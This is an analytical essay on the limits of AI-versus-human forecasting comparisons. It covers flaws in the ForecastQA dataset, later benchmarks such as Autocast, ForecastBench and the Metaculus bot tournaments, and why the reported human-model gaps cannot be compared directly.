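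The three-person checks that Jin and colleagues ran may have missed such faults, because the form asked whether anyone could guess the answer or know it for certain, but not whether the question was clear. A garbled yes-no question can easily pass, since anyone can guess at it. (The checkers also chose a date for each question, which probably explains why the dataset has 218 different time constraints. The first of the month was evidently only a starting point.)

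The evidence-sentence experiment gives a rough upper limit on the share of questions that were unanswerable even with the evidence. BERT-base scored 84.4%. If it guessed on every unanswerable question and got all the others right, about 25% of the questions were unanswerable. The real share must be lower because the model also made ordinary mistakes. However, the experiment can miss other faults. A model can easily answer the volunteers question when given a sentence from the right article, even though nobody could have understood the question in June.

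Questions that nobody can interpret shrink the measured gap between people and models, because both have to guess. If 10% of the test questions were like this, the overall gap of 19.3 points would mean a gap of about 21.4 points on the other 90%.

### Answers that were already known

Other questions need no forecast, including several that Jin and colleagues printed as examples. One asks when summer will end, another how old Roger Federer will be by August 2019, and a third who will host the 2020 Olympics, although the International Olympic Committee had chosen the host in 2013. The certainty check should have removed all of these. The summer question is also unclear, because its evidence sentence treats the American Labor Day weekend as the end of summer, three weeks before the equinox.

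These questions make the gap in forecasting ability look too large. A person with a search engine can look up Federer's birthday, while a model given ten articles about his matches may not find it there. Suppose 10% of the questions were like this, and people answered all of them correctly while the model answered 60% correctly. They would add 4 points to the overall gap, and the gap on the remaining questions would still be 17 points. Such questions would have to make up almost half the test to explain the whole gap.

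One question asks how long Xiyue Wang, an American student imprisoned in Iran, will remain behind bars from August 2019. Jin and colleagues classed it as a subtraction problem, based on a ten-year sentence that the article dated to August 2016, so the expected answer is presumably seven years. Iran released him in a prisoner exchange in December 2019. The article gave only his sentence, so a forecaster who correctly expected an early release would have been marked wrong.

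### Hints in the wording

Because crowdworkers wrote each question from an article reporting the event, the wording often gives part of the event away. One question takes for granted that somebody will attack Saudi oil sites by September 2019, and asks only which country the weapons will come from. The attack took place on 14 September. Someone forecasting on the first of the month would have had to judge whether there would be an attack at all before considering whose weapons it would involve:

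P(attack with Iranian weapons) = P(attack) × P(Iranian weapons, given an attack)

The question reveals the attack, so it tests only the second factor. Both people and models receive this hint, so both scores are probably higher than they would be in real forecasting. The effect on the gap between people and models is harder to predict. Someone who knows about the rivalry between Iran and Saudi Arabia can make more use of the hint, which would favor the students.

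The answer choices can give away even more. For the question about who will drop Japan as a trading partner, the correct answer is South Korea and the wrong choices are South Africa, Syria and Portugal. South Korea is the only neighbor of Japan on the list and by far its largest trading partner of the four, so a reader who had never heard of the quarrel could pick it. Other questions have distractors that could also be correct. The answer to a question about which wild animal will be found on North Carolina's Outer Banks is "horses", but one of the distractors is "turtles", and sea turtles nest there.

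Easy choices may help explain why closed-book BERT-large scored almost 20 points above random guessing. Some of that lead is legitimate, since knowing that governments usually survive the month is part of forecasting. But the model could also have learned crowdworkers' habits from thousands of training questions, which the seven students had not seen. Any points gained that way make the gap between the model and the students look smaller than the real difference in forecasting ability. Training a model on the choices alone would show how well it could pick the answer without seeing the question. Closed-book BERT-base got 69.5% of the questions with the answer "yes" right and 62.9% of those with the answer "no", so the bias is not a simple preference for "yes".

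The training questions could also have revealed outcomes. Jin and colleagues divided the dataset 80/10/10 into questions for training, tuning and testing, and they don't mention separating them by date. A training question about South Korea's new export rules in September would give the model information about a test question set in August. Zou and colleagues give the example of a training question on whether President Biden will pass a stimulus, which would reveal the answer to a test question on whether Donald Trump will win the 2020 election. The time constraint on the articles retrieved for each question doesn't prevent the model from learning outcomes in training. Such leaks would raise the model's score but not the students', so the real gap between them would be larger.

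### Tournament questions

Zou and colleagues built the Autocast dataset to avoid most of these problems. They collected 6,707 questions that experienced forecasters had written for three forecasting tournaments before anyone knew the answers. All the test questions resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022, and the training questions came from before that. The human forecasts also predate the outcomes.

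On true/false questions, the best model scored 65.4%, while the crowd (the combined forecast of the tournament participants) scored 92.4%. On multiple-choice questions, the crowd scored 81.0% and no model reached 37%. The models included versions of T5, a Google language model from 2019.

News articles helped more than they had in ForecastQA. Adding ten retrieved articles raised the largest T5 model's accuracy from 60.0% to 65.4% on true/false questions and from 26.8% to 35.8% on multiple choice. The smallest model gained only 0.7 points on true/false. This fits the suspicion that BERT was too weak to benefit from its articles, though better questions and a different way of combining the articles may also have helped.

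The crowd's 92.4% is partly due to timing. Zou and colleagues used the last crowd forecast before each question closed, when the outcome of many questions was nearly obvious. Their models could also use news up to that point, so comparing them with the crowd is reasonable. But the 13-point gap between the crowd and the ForecastQA students doesn't show that tournament forecasters are that much better, because the students often had to stop reading weeks before the event.

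Two years later, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues came much closer to the crowd in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). Their system used GPT-4 to write search queries, choose and summarize news articles, and produce several forecasts, which it then averaged. They tested it on questions that opened after the model's training text ended. The system had a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd, and its accuracy was 71.5% against 77.0%. (These Brier scores use the version that is half the size of ForecastQA's.)

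### Memory and leaks in tests on past events

A current model's score on ForecastQA, even one above 79.4%, would mostly measure how much information about 2019 it retained from training, because current models are trained on text from long after that year. The dataset has also been public for years, so its questions and answers may be in the training text.

RoBERTa's training text overlapped with only two months of the questions, but a current model's overlaps with all of them. A fair rerun would need a model trained only on text from before 2019, and its results would reveal little about the ability of current models. Telling a current model to ignore the outcomes in its training text would not solve the problem, because it may be unable to reliably distinguish a recalled outcome from a good guess. The students could at least skip questions whose outcomes they remembered.

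Using newer questions removes the most obvious form of memorization, but Paleka and colleagues warned that tests on past events can leak answers in other ways. A developer's stated cut-off date for training text may be inexact, so a model may have been trained on text about later events. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects only questions that already have answers, and one asks whether something will happen before 2030. That question can only have been settled by 2026 if the thing has happened, so the answer must be "yes". A model can learn this pattern without any information about the subject. El Lahib and colleagues found that search results can also leak later information, even with Google's date limit.

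These problems mostly disappear when people and models forecast events that have not happened yet, but then everyone has to wait for the results.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test that continually adds questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are made. In its first results, on 200 questions, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) clearly beat the best language model.

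By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. The test for a difference between Cassi and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that equally accurate forecasters would show a difference at least as large about 41% of the time. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove equal accuracy, and the institute said that the evidence favored parity over an AI lead.

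ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. A program generates "dataset questions" from sources such as stock prices and economic statistics. "Market questions" come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, like most of the questions in ForecastQA. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, which is less surprising because computers are good at processing long series of numbers. In July, Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. In April, the superforecasters had still led the best AI system on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on a 100-point scale.

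Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the result, disputed the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which tend to be more accurate. The newer models also answered different questions from the superforecasters, and Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* quotes the institute's confirmation that the two sets do not overlap.

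The institute compares superforecasters' results from 2024 with models' results from 2026 by adjusting scores for question difficulty. Roughly, if superforecasters beat a reference forecast by some margin in 2024 and a model beats it by the same margin in 2026, the two count as equally good. This is fair only if the reference was equally hard to beat in both years. The institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

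Luck may also affect the rankings, because ForecastBench tests many systems and the top scores will be partly due to chance. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that only one of them still did in April, after more questions had resolved. But by July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

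A model can also do well on market questions by copying the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. *The copier line*, a forum post from August 2026, calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had seen and that none demonstrably beat it. A high score on market questions may therefore reflect the traders' skill more than the model's. Copying is a weaker explanation for scores on the dataset questions, because most of them have no market to copy.

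### Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the gap of two years by giving the same new questions to professional forecasters and AI systems, or "bots". It combines the forecasts of each side and compares them using

score = 100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros)

where p_bots and p_pros are the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. At −20, the bots gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

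| Period | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots and found them statistically tied (p = 0.935). Individually, the professionals still did better. Four of them beat every bot, and they took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Choosing the bots well mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

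The bots did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won it for the first time. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places. A year earlier, a bot that Metaculus built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished 37th of 551.

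A place in the Cup also depends on how many questions a forecaster answers, which favours bots because they don't get tired or go on holiday. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bot that came 37th of 551 was also 37th of the 51 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so it mainly beat people who had answered fewer. Answering more questions can't fully explain a first place, because the winner also has to beat the people who answered nearly all of them. The professionals' lead in Wilson's individual rankings is compatible with the bots' victory in the Cup, since the two contests had different questions and different human entrants.

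de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, changed his mind over the same period. In 2025 he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and by August 2026 he thought they were close. He has worked with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament scores point the same way. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, went further and wrote that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions. Whether this extends to conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, was still to be established.

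### Why the gaps can't be subtracted

People led by 19.3 points in ForecastQA and by 0.26 points in the summer 2026 Metaculus comparison. The tests differ in almost everything that affects a score, so the difference between these leads doesn't measure how much models have gained on people.

| Comparison | Questions | People | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastQA | Crowdworkers' questions about 2019 news | Up to seven students, by majority vote | Accuracy |
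| Autocast | Tournament questions | Tournament crowd | Accuracy |
| ForecastBench | Data series and prediction markets | Superforecasters in 2024 | Adjusted Brier score |
| Metaculus, summer 2026 | New tournament questions | Ten professionals | Logarithm of a probability ratio |

Converting the scores to a common scale would not be enough. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* defines as

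Brier Index = (1 − √Brier) × 100%

using the half-size Brier score, so that always answering 50/50 gives 50%. The most accurate ForecastQA model scored 0.537 on yes-no questions, which is 0.2685 on the half-size scale and gives an index of about 48%. The best models on ForecastBench had 67.9% in early 2026. The difference of about 20 points combines any improvement in the models with the change of questions and ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty. On a question such as whether a stable government will fall by Friday, anyone who gives "no" a probability of 98% will almost certainly score near 100%. A test with many questions like that gives everyone a high index, including BERT.
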